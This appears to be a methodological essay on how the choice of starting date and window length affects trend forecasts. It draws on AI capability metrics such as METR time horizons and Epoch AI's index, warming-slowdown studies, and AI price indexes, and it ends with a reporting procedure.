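Counting from the previous model causes a different problem. On 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, an article in the news outlet Puck, described a shift across the AI industry from giant leaps to incremental gains. Wildeford's *GPT-5* called the model a small step for intelligence. GPT-5 did no better than xAI's Grok 4 on the first two ARC-AGI tests, and its advance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was in line with the trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that the story of AI hitting a wall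 was wrong and an example of "expectations shaping reality".

GPT-5's name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but people who followed AI closely had already used o3, released less than four months earlier. On the mock mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 91%, o3 scored 84%, and GPT-4 scored 1%. The gain was therefore 7 points when measured from o3 and 90 points when measured from GPT-4.

Epoch AI compared GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 with GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 and found dramatic gains both times. For each step, it chose well-known benchmarks on which the older model had struggled. Like counting from a benchmark's launch, this choice favours large gains, but it does so for both generations. On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-4 already scored 92%, so GPT-5 could have gained at most 8 points.

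Epoch AI also compared METR's time horizons, which rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gain was smaller, but the pace was slightly faster. GPT-4 came almost 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. A 36-fold rise is 5.2 doublings and a 25-fold rise is 4.6, so the horizon doubled every 6.5 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

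The capability index makes the same point more strongly. In one edition GPT-5 is 2.9 points above o3 and 24.2 points above GPT-4. The second gap is more than eight times the first, which explains how the model could seem disappointing to one person and impressive to another. But GPT-5 followed o3 by 113 days and GPT-4 by 2.4 years:

2.9 points / 0.31 years = about 9 points a year

24.2 points / 2.4 years = about 10 points a year

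GPT-5 improved only a little on o3, mainly because it came out so soon afterward. The size of the improvement matters to someone deciding whether to replace o3, but to judge whether progress has slowed, we have to divide it by the time between the two releases.

OpenAI also made each step smaller by releasing models more often. The next table uses the scores in Epoch AI's earlier edition to split the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 into five steps.

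| Step | Points gained | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.7 | 426 | 2 |
| GPT-4o to o1-mini | 8.4 | 122 | 25 |
| o1-mini to o1 | 4.0 | 96 | 15 |
| o1 to o3 | 3.4 | 120 | 10 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 5.8 | 113 | 19 |

If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen all 24 points at once instead of in five steps, each less than half that size.

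In this edition GPT-5 is 5.8 points above o3 instead of 2.9, which raises the rate since o3 from 9 points a year to 19. The rate since GPT-4 stays at 10. Dividing by time makes gains comparable, but GPT-5 came out only 113 days after o3, so a revision of three points doubles the annual rate. Such revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, a score of 154.0 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the 15 points a year that Epoch AI found after April 2024, a model should gain 4.6 points in 113 days. GPT-5's gain over o3 is below that in one edition and above it in the other, so it was too uncertain to show whether progress had slowed or sped up.

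## How the length of the window changes forecast error

A three-point revision doubled GPT-5's annual rate of progress over a 113-day window but barely changed the rate over 2.4 years. Longer windows reduce the effect of such accidents but include older years that may no longer resemble the present. Statisticians have worked out the size of both effects, so we can calculate when an earlier starting date makes a forecast better or worse.

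### Error from the slope and error from the future

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of σ²:

this year's logarithm = last year's logarithm + μ + shock

The random walk also works for a quantity that grows. Its shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year raises the level in every later year. A least-squares trend line usually assumes that observations scatter around a fixed line, and that a value above the line this year does not make one more likely next year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line on average, especially over short periods.

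To forecast, they average the yearly changes over the last m years. Everything between the first and last observation cancels in that average, so this is the end-point rule. They then extend the estimated drift τ years from the latest value. The variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ shocks that have not happened yet, each with a variance of σ², which past data cannot remove. The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. An average of m shocks has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting the slope τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ and the variance of that error by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the window, most of the error variance comes from the slope.

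For a forecast five years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 17.5σ² with a two-year window and about 9.2σ² with a six-year window. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.4 times as large with the shorter window. Even an infinitely long window would leave a variance of 5σ².

How much this matters depends on σ. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard disks fell about 44% a year, with σ = 0.32. A typical five-year forecast would miss by a factor of 3.8 using two years of data and 2.6 using six. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 57% a year, with σ = 0.83, and the same forecasts would typically miss by factors of 32 and 12. Technologies that improved faster were generally more erratic. Training compute and METR's time horizons have both grown faster than DNA sequencing costs fell, so if the pattern extends to them, long forecasts of either will be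 very unreliable.

Forecasters rarely know σ and have to estimate it from the same few years. A 95% range must extend 2.6 estimated standard errors in each direction with six yearly changes, and 12.7 with only two. The range is so much wider with two because they may be close together by luck, making the series look much steadier than it is.

In a random walk, more frequent measurements give a much better estimate of σ but don't improve the estimate of the slope. Measuring monthly for two years gives 24 changes instead of two, but the estimated slope still depends only on the first and last values, and its variance is still σ²/2. Testing more models within the same two years therefore can't replace a longer window.

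### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible date they estimated the drift from five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

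The errors grew with the forecast period roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation, meaning that part of one year's shock carries over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the errors well, but they chose that value to do so, and a weighted average of estimates from the individual series was only 0.25. The simple formula is therefore better for comparing windows than for judging how wrong a forecast might be.

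They also varied the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes. Forecast errors kept falling up to the longest window, by about as much as they should if the drift never changed. Some of the technologies had clear changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to cancel the benefit of more data.

This is good evidence for early starting dates, with two reservations. First, the sample excludes 13 technologies that failed a significance test, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to exclude. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was more likely to fail the test, so the selection favours steady trends and thus long windows. Second, most of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals whose costs fell by around a tenth a year or less.

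*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than those based on calendar time. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

### When old data mislead

Now suppose the slope changed by Δ during the window, and k of the m years came before the change. The estimated slope then mixes the old rate with the new one and is off by Δk/m on average. Over τ years, this adds up to a bias of

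τΔk/m

The forecast is too low if growth sped up and too high if it slowed. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

σ²(τ + τ²/m) + (τΔk/m)²

A longer window reduces the variance, but each extra year from before the change increases the bias.

The next table gives typical errors for a five-year forecast with σ = 0.3. The quantity has tripled each year for the last two years, and the rows differ in how fast it grew before that. An entry of 3.5 means the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of 3.5.

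| Yearly growth before the change | Last 2 years only | 3 years, 1 of them old | 6 years, 4 of them old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (no change) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.7-fold | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.3-fold | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.5 | 4.9 | 12 |

If growth was 2.7-fold before the change, the old years are slightly misleading but still worth including, because discarding them would raise the typical error from a factor of 2.6 to 3.5. If growth was only 1.5-fold, including all four old years raises the error to a factor of 12.

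With n years since the change, dropping all k old years reduces the expected squared error when

|Δ| > σ√(1/k + 1/n)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two slopes, estimated separately. The length of the forecast cancels out, so the same starting date is better for forecasting one year ahead or ten. In the table the threshold is 0.26, which corresponds to earlier growth of about 2.3-fold. (Δ here is the true change. Even with no change at all, two estimated slopes typically differ by about one standard error, so seeing a difference of that size isn't a reason to drop data.)

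In the row for 2.3-fold growth, three years do better than either two or six. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show for a broad class of regression models that the best window can include some data from before a break. In the simple case here, their result for the best share of old data in the window becomes

best share of old data = σ²/(2nΔ²)

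This gives 32% for the 2.3-fold row, or about one old year in three. The 1.5-fold row gives 5%, which rounds to no old years, and the 2.7-fold row gives more than 100%, so the forecaster should keep all the old years. Old data are also more useful if the series was less erratic before the break.

The formula requires the date and size of the break, which forecasters usually have to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann measured the effect of estimating them by forecasting one step ahead in thousands of simulated series. In one experiment, a small break came after 75 of 100 observations. A forecaster who knew the date of the break and discarded the older data had a squared error 25% lower than one who used all the data. When the forecaster had to estimate the date, the reduction was 14%. Averaging forecasts from many starting dates, without estimating when the break occurred, reduced the error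 by 21%.

When the break was large, its date was easy to find. Discarding the data before the estimated date cut the squared error by 60%, while averaging cut it by 44%. In another experiment, the shocks became four times as large but the underlying relationship stayed the same. Discarding the earlier data raised the squared error by 17%, even for a forecaster who knew the exact date of the change.

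None of these methods protects against a break after the forecast. If the slope changes by Δ the day after the forecast, every window gives a bias of τΔ, however well it fitted the past. Forecasts that extended the 3.4-month doubling of training compute beyond 2017 failed partly for this reason.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the analyst fixed the starting date without looking at the results. Analysts who try several dates and report the most striking slope will find striking slopes more often than the interval implies.

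Having even two start dates to choose from is enough to bias a forecast. Suppose growth is steady with σ = 0.3, and an analyst calculates the slope over the last two years and over the last six, then reports the steeper one. Each slope is right on average, but the steeper of the two overstates yearly growth by an average of 0.07 in logarithms, which makes a five-year forecast about 40% too high. The bias grows when there are more dates to choose from.

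Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, provides a test that accounts for searching across many dates for a change. For a single slope, the analyst estimates the change at every candidate date, divides each estimate by its standard error, squares the result and keeps the largest value. The analyst then compares that value with the maxima that chance alone would produce.

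In a 2003 correction to the paper, Andrews gives the 5% significance threshold as 3.79 for one date fixed in advance and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the series. The square roots of these thresholds show that the change must be almost three standard errors with a search, instead of about two with a fixed date. In series with no change, a value of 7.12 or more occurs less than 1% of the time at a fixed date but 10% of the time in a search.

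A break can therefore make a forecast badly wrong even when it is too small to pass a statistical test. In the table above, a change from 1.5-fold to 3-fold growth is 2.7 standard errors, just short of Andrews's threshold, though this comparison is rough because six years are far too few for the test to be accurate. Someone who kept the old years until the test confirmed a break would have a typical error of a factor of 12 instead of 3.5. The test is good for avoiding false claims of acceleration but less useful for choosing a window.

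Recent changes are especially hard to test because the search leaves out the last 15% of the series, where slopes would depend on very few observations. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) presents a method that works with as few as one observation after the possible change. The method can show that the newest values don't fit the old pattern, but one or two observations can't give a reliable new slope.

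### The warming slowdown after 1998

Climate scientists have argued about this problem at length. Risbey (2018) mentions more than two hundred articles on a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming, most of which compare a trend of a decade or two with some other period. In one of them, Fyfe and colleagues claimed that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested that claim by simulation. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature records covering 1972 to 2014, assuming that the trend and year-to-year variability of the earlier period had not changed. They counted how many records contained at least one 14-year stretch with a trend as low as the real one. They did the same for 2000–2012, which other researchers had suggested was a slowdown. HadCRUT4 and GISTEMP are two standard temperature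 records, and HadCRUT4 shows less recent warming because it leaves out much of the fast-warming Arctic.

| Record and period | Earlier trend, °C a decade | Slow trend, °C a decade | Chance of at least one stretch this slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4, 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 31% |
| GISTEMP, 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 73% |
| HadCRUT4, 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 65% |
| GISTEMP, 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 96% |

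If someone had picked the 14 years from 2001 at random, the chance of such a low trend would have been under 2% in HadCRUT4 and under 10% in GISTEMP. But people noticed those years because the trend was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this to rolling two dice until both show a one and then claiming the dice are loaded. For the case in the last row of the table, it would have been surprising if the record had no such slow stretch.

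Even these percentages are probably too low, because the simulations searched only for stretches of 14 or 13 years, and people had also chosen those lengths after seeing the data.

Rahmstorf and colleagues found a second problem in claims of a slowdown. Many analysts fitted two lines that did not meet, but tested only the slopes, not the jump between them. A test that counts both changes gives a p-value of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for a third record, from the US agency NOAA, before any correction for choosing the date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet in 2001, no record showed a change with even 80% confidence.

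The temperature record alone therefore gave no reason to forecast slower warming. This is consistent with the IPCC's view that natural variability and weaker heating both slowed warming after 1998, because scientists can identify the physical causes of a fluctuation even if it is no larger than usual.

The same paper rejected claims that warming had accelerated, which three record-hot years in a row had prompted, but noted that later data might show that an acceleration had begun around 2014. Nine years later, two of its authors, Foster and Rahmstorf, reported a statistically significant increase in the warming rate after removing known natural influences, in *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (2026). According to newmobility.news' *One more warning* (2026), the rate rose from about 0.2 °C a decade between 1970 and 2015 to about 0.35 °C since. JIRCAS, a Japanese research centre,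 reports that the acceleration is more than 98% certain in every data set the two authors examined.

The two papers are consistent. A change of the same size was easier to detect in the later one because it had eight or nine more years of data and removed much of the noise by correcting for El Niño and the solar cycle. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* adds that one of the two methods estimated the date of the change from the data instead of assuming it. A commentary on the climate science blog RealClimate (2026) is more cautious, describing only "some evidence for acceleration". Still, the 2017 result shows that failing to detect a change is weak evidence that none has occurred, particularly in the first few years.

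### Applying this to AI

The forum post on METR's time horizons estimated growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. With five years of data before the change and two after, the rule above favours dropping the older years unless σ exceeds about 1.4, well above the 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A change at a date found by searching could be proved only if σ were below about 0.5. So counting from 2024 may well give the better forecast, even though nobody can establish that the trend broke then. But the tenfold estimate attracted attention because it was high, so the true change is probably somewhat smaller.

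This calculation treats time horizons as a simple random walk, but AI series differ from one in several ways, and they are very short. Epoch AI located its 2024 breakpoint with 17 observations, while Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations used at least 100. A run of lucky shocks in a random walk can also look just like a bend in a trend. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish the two among the major advances of the preceding fifteen years, but these tests need long series. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their own series, often 15 or 20 years long, much too short for such tests.

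The formula assumes that the latest value is exact, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A measurement error in that value shifts the whole forecast, and a longer window doesn't remove it.

Many AI trends also include only models that set a record, so the scores in them can only rise. If a model scores too high by luck, its score remains the record until another model beats it, while a score that is too low is usually left out of the series. The errors in a series of records are therefore neither symmetrical nor independent, although the formulas require them to be both.

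Records also rise when companies release more models. Suppose every model in a given year is equally capable, and each score has a random error of about two points. The best of two models will score about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points too high. If the number of releases grew from two to ten a year, the record would rise two points without any improvement in the models, which would look like three months of progress on an index that normally rises 8 points a year.

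Finally, the tests change over time. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem because a television set of 1970 was not the same product as one of 1950. When METR switched to a new task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, with no new models added. That raises the yearly logarithmic growth rate by about 0.52, twice the change that would justify dropping the old years in the example with σ = 0.3. A forecaster who treated it as a real change in the trend would discard good data only because the test had changed.

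## How forecasters choose and report a starting date

The formulas for forecast error assume that a forecaster knows how erratic a series is and when its trend changed. Nobody knows either from a few years of AI data, so forecasters have to rely on practical rules, most of which come from predicting sales, prices and populations.

### Which years are relevant

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School compiled the best-known forecasting rules. *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, a checklist from the handbook he edited, summarizes the subject in 139 principles and states when each applies and how strong the evidence for it is. The principle that matters most for starting dates is to use all relevant data, especially for long-term forecasts. But in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, Armstrong (2001) admits that this principle rests mainly on received wisdom and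 has little evidence to support it.

The limited evidence on how much past data to use is mixed. One study of US population forecasts found that using up to ten years of data improved accuracy, but additional years helped little except in fast-growing states. A study of consumer product sales found that more data did not significantly improve accuracy. Armstrong considers fewer than five observations risky and otherwise prefers more data to less.

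He also cites six studies in which more data improved accuracy at longer forecast horizons. This is compatible with the earlier result that the better starting date is the same for forecasting one year ahead or ten, because the horizon still affects how much the better date helps. If growth is steady, using six years of data instead of two lowers the typical error of a one-year forecast by 12% and of a ten-year forecast by 33%. The one-year gain is smaller because most of the error at that horizon comes from unpredictable shocks, which more data doesn't reduce.

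The hard part of applying the principle is deciding which data are relevant. Armstrong's example is a long-term forecast of American gasoline prices, using data up to 1981. Annual figures went back to 1935, but he leaves out the Great Depression and the Second World War as unrepresentative and starts in 1946. After he adjusts for inflation, most of the upward trend disappears, but a steep rise from 1979 to 1981 remains. He blames that rise on collusion among oil producers, which economists expect to break down, so he suggests replacing those three prices with the highest price of the preceding ten years.

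Every choice in this example has a reason that doesn't depend on the slope it produces. The example is therefore a good model for AI, where "since 2012" or "since the first reasoning models" can also be a claim about what drives progress. However, Armstrong wrote two decades after 1981 and knew that gasoline prices had fallen back. A forecaster in 1981 would have found it harder to dismiss the three newest observations.

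Armstrong also warns that an apparent break in the data may be a mistake. In a 1957 paper, the economist Robert Solow saw that his data for 1943–1949 ran parallel to the earlier years but at a higher level, and he spent half a page explaining this "structural shift". A critic later showed that it came from arithmetic errors. Small errors in the starting value can also have a large effect on a forecast. In another of Armstrong's examples, a forecaster knows exactly how a population changes and its current size to within 1%, yet the forecast of its change over two periods is uncertain by 37% in either direction.

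Armstrong advises weighting recent data heavily if measurement errors are small, the series is stable and the forecast horizon is short. A forecast of the 2030s based on METR's time horizons meets none of these conditions. For forecasting large changes, he ranks historical data last, behind field experiments, laboratory experiments and comparable situations.

### Comparing one advance with the past

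AI Impacts has faced a related problem in its research on sudden jumps in technology. It measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals:

size of jump in years = unexpected gain / earlier yearly rate

AI Impacts looks for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A long record may contain several rates, so where the pace visibly changes, AI Impacts divides the record into successive trends and compares each new advance with the trend it interrupted. Choosing where to divide the record is a judgement, but it avoids comparing a modern advance with an average that includes a much slower century.

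The choice of starting date doesn't always matter. On Epoch AI's capability index, the jump that came with reasoning models equals about nine months of progress if the earlier trend starts with GPT-4, and about five months if it starts with the next model to set a record. Either way, the jump is far less than ten years of progress.

### Damped trends

Armstrong advises caution about extending trends when the future is uncertain. A damped trend puts this into practice by assuming that growth gradually slows. For a forecast h periods ahead, the formula is

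forecast = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest slope

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged. With φ = 0.9, each period adds 90% as much as the one before.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the level and slope are in logarithms. If the quantity has been doubling every year, five more years at that rate would multiply it by 32. With φ = 0.9, the forecast for those five years is 3.7 doublings, which multiply it by 13. Forecast growth over all future years adds up to φ/(1 − φ) = 9 doublings, so the method also implies a ceiling on the quantity.

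Spyros Makridakis began the M competitions to compare forecasting methods on large collections of real series. In M3 (2000) and M4 (2018), forecasts with a damped trend were more accurate on average than forecasts from the same method with an undamped trend. But most of those series came from business and economics, and few grew as fast as AI measures do.

Damping helps when growth slows, as it did for training compute. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 4,600, and damping with φ = 0.9 a year reduces that factor to about 110. But damping would have made some forecasts of METR's time horizons worse, because growth sped up and the slopes since 2019 and 2023 were already too low for 2026.

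### Averaging over starting dates

Forecasters can also avoid picking a single starting date by making the same forecast from several and averaging the results. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (2011), Pesaran and Andreas Pick found that, for random walks whose drift changes, averaging gave smaller errors than using a single starting date unless the change was very small. The forecaster doesn't need to know when the change happened.

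The invented series from the beginning shows the effect. It grew 10% a year until 2020 and then doubled every year. In 2022, two forecasters tried to predict its value in 2025. The table also includes the geometric mean of their forecasts.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Value for 2025 | If doubling continues | If growth returns to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted from 2000 | 4,200 | 5.1 times too low | 1.2 times too high |
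| Counted from 2020 | 21,500 | exact | 6.0 times too high |
| Average of the two | 9,500 | 2.3 times too low | 2.7 times too high |

The average is never the best forecast in the table, but its worst error is about half that of either forecast alone. However, 9,500 matches neither possible outcome, so someone deciding whether to build for 4,000 or 20,000 needs to see the two forecasts separately.

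Averaging also gives recent years more weight without discarding old ones. If a forecaster averages the slopes from windows of one to six years, the latest year appears in all six windows and gets 41% of the total weight, while the oldest appears in only one and gets less than 3%.

### Testing the rule on past dates

A forecaster can test a rule for choosing the starting date by applying it at earlier dates and checking how accurate the forecasts would have been. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies, and Epoch AI did it for its capability index, using expanding windows.

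Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 wanted to predict METR's 50% time horizon for November 2025. OpenAI's o1 had just reached about 40 minutes. Starting the trend at GPT-2 in 2019 gave a doubling time of 207 days and a forecast of about 130 minutes. Starting it at GPT-4 in 2023 gave a doubling time of 180 days and a forecast of about 155 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes, more than double either forecast.

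The forecast from the later start was closer, but it still missed by a factor of two. The two forecasts were much closer to each other than to the result, so the choice between these starting dates wasn't the main problem. One test also isn't enough to conclude that later starts are better. A rule for choosing the start needs to beat the alternatives at many past dates, preferably in more than one series, and few AI series are long enough for that.

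The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that AGI forecasting also lacks resolved forecasts, meaning predictions whose outcomes are now known. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers directed and checked it. It recommends that independent institutions test influential forecasting models by varying their assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens.

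### What AI forecasters report now

METR comes closest to good practice because it prints the doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 in one table, so readers can see that the doubling time depends on the starting date. But METR leaves readers to judge how likely each trend is to continue.

Epoch AI gives more explicit reasons for splitting its capability index in 2024 than for the starting dates in its shorter data insights. A reader who sees only that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 can't tell what the growth rate would have been with a starting date of 2018 or 2022.

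The UK AI Security Institute has a sensible reason for measuring its shorter doubling time for cyber tasks from the arrival of reasoning models. But the revised figure reflects both a later starting date and results from newer models. To separate the two effects, readers need to see doubling times calculated from the old and new starting dates using the same data.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, simulates many futures using a range of values for the current doubling time, so its forecast includes uncertainty about the slope. The range still comes from the forecasters' judgement about which past years to trust, so they need to explain that judgement as carefully as METR explains its tasks.

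### Zhu's price per completed task

The usual way to avoid choosing a convenient window is to state the rule for choosing it in advance. Zhu (2026) did this in *The Price of Intelligence* but still had to withdraw the result.

Zhu estimates how fast AI prices fall after allowing for improvements in the models. He does so in two units. One is the price per million tokens, which is what sellers advertise. The other is the price per completed benchmark task:

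price per task = price per token × tokens used per task

Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the price per task can rise while the price per token falls.

To separate price from quality, Zhu fits an equation to the models on sale over several consecutive months:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes. From each fit, Zhu keeps the change between the last two months, then moves the window forward a month and fits the equation again. He chains these changes into an index. He prefers this to a single fit because β fell from 0.79 to 0.45 over the period, meaning buyers paid a shrinking premium for extra capability.

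In this method, the length of the rolling window also determines the starting date. A 13-month window cannot measure any change until twelve months after the data begin. The task data begin in March 2025, so the index starts in September 2025 with a 7-month window and in March 2026 with a 13-month window.

Zhu used the longest window that left the token and task series with at least twelve monthly values in common. With data up to August 2026, a seven-month window leaves exactly twelve and a thirteen-month window leaves six. This rule is reasonable because a long window makes each monthly estimate steadier, and the minimum of twelve prevents a yearly rate from being calculated from only a few months.

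In the paper's first version, dated 1 September 2026, the seven-month window showed the price per token falling by about 40% a year and the price per task rising by 60%. The 95% interval for the price per task ran from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise. With the thirteen-month window, the price per task fell by 60% a year, faster than the 52% fall in the price per token. (Those two rates also cover different periods, because the token series starts in January 2025.)

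Zhu therefore claimed only that the price per task had moved differently from the token price over the same months, not that it had risen. Relative to the price per token, the price per task grew 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from 1.02-fold to 7-fold. The gap between the two rates can be estimated more precisely than either rate because both series use the same list prices. If a sample happens to include unusually cheap offers, both rates come out too low, and much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. The interval included a gap of zero when Zhu treated the two errors as independent, but narrowly excluded it when he resampled the same offers for both series together.

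This evidence was weak, and Zhu withdrew the result in the November version, which ends the main period in July instead of August. With that change, the price per task rises by about 120% a year with the seven-month window and falls by 38% with the thirteen-month one, and every interval includes zero. The seven-month series also has only eleven values with a July end date, so it would no longer meet the original minimum.

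Zhu dropped August because the data source changed. Prices up to July came from archived web pages, while nearly all August prices came from live ones. Only 9 of the 295 offers in the July data appeared under the same label in August. Among the models he could match under any label, the median price hadn't changed. A large fall between the two months therefore probably came from the change in data, much like the apparent speed-up when METR changed its task suite.

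But Zhu made this decision after seeing the August result, and a check he had chosen beforehand would have kept the month. He discloses this and reports the results with and without it. This was better than following the check and relying on a figure he had good reason to distrust, although readers now have to trust his judgement as well as his rule.

The end date matters for the token price too. The revised paper gives these estimates:

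| Months covered | Rolling window | Change in quality-adjusted token price a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2026 | 7 months | −27% |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 13 months | −52% |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 13 months | −39% |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | 13 months | −35% |
| January 2026 to July 2026 | 25 months | +6% |

Adding one month at the end increases the yearly price fall from 39% to 52%. The last row covers only half a year, and its interval runs from a 28% fall to a 62% rise, so it's poor evidence that prices stopped falling.

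### Epoch AI's price declines

Other estimates of how fast AI prices are falling are far higher. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch AI used only data since January 2024, the median was 200-fold.

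The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its most popular work of 2025, so the later start leaves little more than a year of data. Something that costs $100 today will cost 4 cents in two years if prices fall 50-fold a year, and a quarter of a cent if they fall 200-fold a year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were the most recent and that it was less clear whether they would persist.

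In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold over a year. If this measures roughly the same thing, both earlier rates were too fast for 2026, and the one with the later starting date was much further off. With METR's horizons, by contrast, the most recent slope gave the best forecast. Neither case justifies a general preference for early or late starting dates.

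Epoch AI's figures also differ from Zhu's because Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu averages across all models on sale. A cheap new model can immediately cut the price of an old capability while most other prices stay the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) add in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Someone who always buys the best model may therefore see no fall in price.

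### A procedure for reporting

These rules and cases suggest the following steps.

1. Write down the question and the forecast horizon. "How much cheaper has GPT-4's level of performance become?" and "What will a company's AI bill be in 2028?" need different data.
2. Choose the starting date before calculating the slope, and give a reason that would still hold if the slope came out differently. A change of method or the first reliable measurement is a reason. The year when growth picked up isn't.
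3. Calculate the result from every other date that an informed critic might reasonably prefer, and show the results together. Do the same for the end date if the newest observation is unusual.
4. Report the total change as well as the rate. "Down 41% in six months" contains information that "down 65% a year" hides, even though the yearly rate follows from it.
5. Apply the rule at past dates and report how far the forecasts missed, including those from the rejected starting dates.
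6. If several slopes remain plausible, give each a probability. A forecaster who thinks the recent slope has a 60% chance of continuing should say so and show what happens in the other 40%.
7. Say in advance what would change the choice.

Last, the forecaster can extrapolate each slope to the next observation. In the invented series, the slope since 2000 gives about 3,100 for 2023 and the slope since 2020 gives about 5,400. A forecaster who favours the recent slope could promise to reconsider if the 2023 value is below 4,100, the geometric midpoint. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for policymakers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help.

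### Rewriting a claim about token prices

Fortune (2026) reported in September that "the AI token is getting cheaper, fast". It cited data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen about 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to 68 cents.

Fortune states its starting date, but that date is a peak, which is a poor starting point for judging a trend because any later price is lower by definition. A price with no trend that randomly moves up or down by about 10% a month will, on average, be about 20% below its highest point of the past twelve months. A fall of 41% is larger than that, but some of it may still come from starting at the peak.

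A fairer version would be:

> In early September 2026, American businesses in Ramp's data paid 68 cents per million tokens, 47 cents less than at the peak in March. We don't give a yearly rate because a six-month period that starts at a peak is a poor basis for one. Part of the price drop may reflect a change in what businesses buy, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

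The next figure to add is the change since September 2025, which covers a full year and has a starting date based on the calendar rather than the price.

### Whether many windows bury the finding

If a report shows every reasonable window, readers may conclude that the data can support anything, and someone who dislikes a clear result can add weak windows until it looks doubtful. People who claimed that global warming had slowed relied on one badly chosen starting year, 1998, and a table that gave it the same prominence as 1951 would have helped their case.

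The remedy is for forecasters to lead with the result they chose in advance and give a reason for every alternative. Half a year of prices doesn't deserve as much weight as two years. If the alternatives agree, one sentence can report them. Zhu calculated the fall in token prices in fifteen ways, and in thirteen of them the quality-adjusted price fell faster than the prices of individual models. The two exceptions cover only the first seven months of 2026. The fifteen results share most of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations, but they show that the finding's direction doesn't depend on one convenient window. The withdrawn result for completed tasks changed sign between two windows, which readers of the first version could see because Zhu had printed both.
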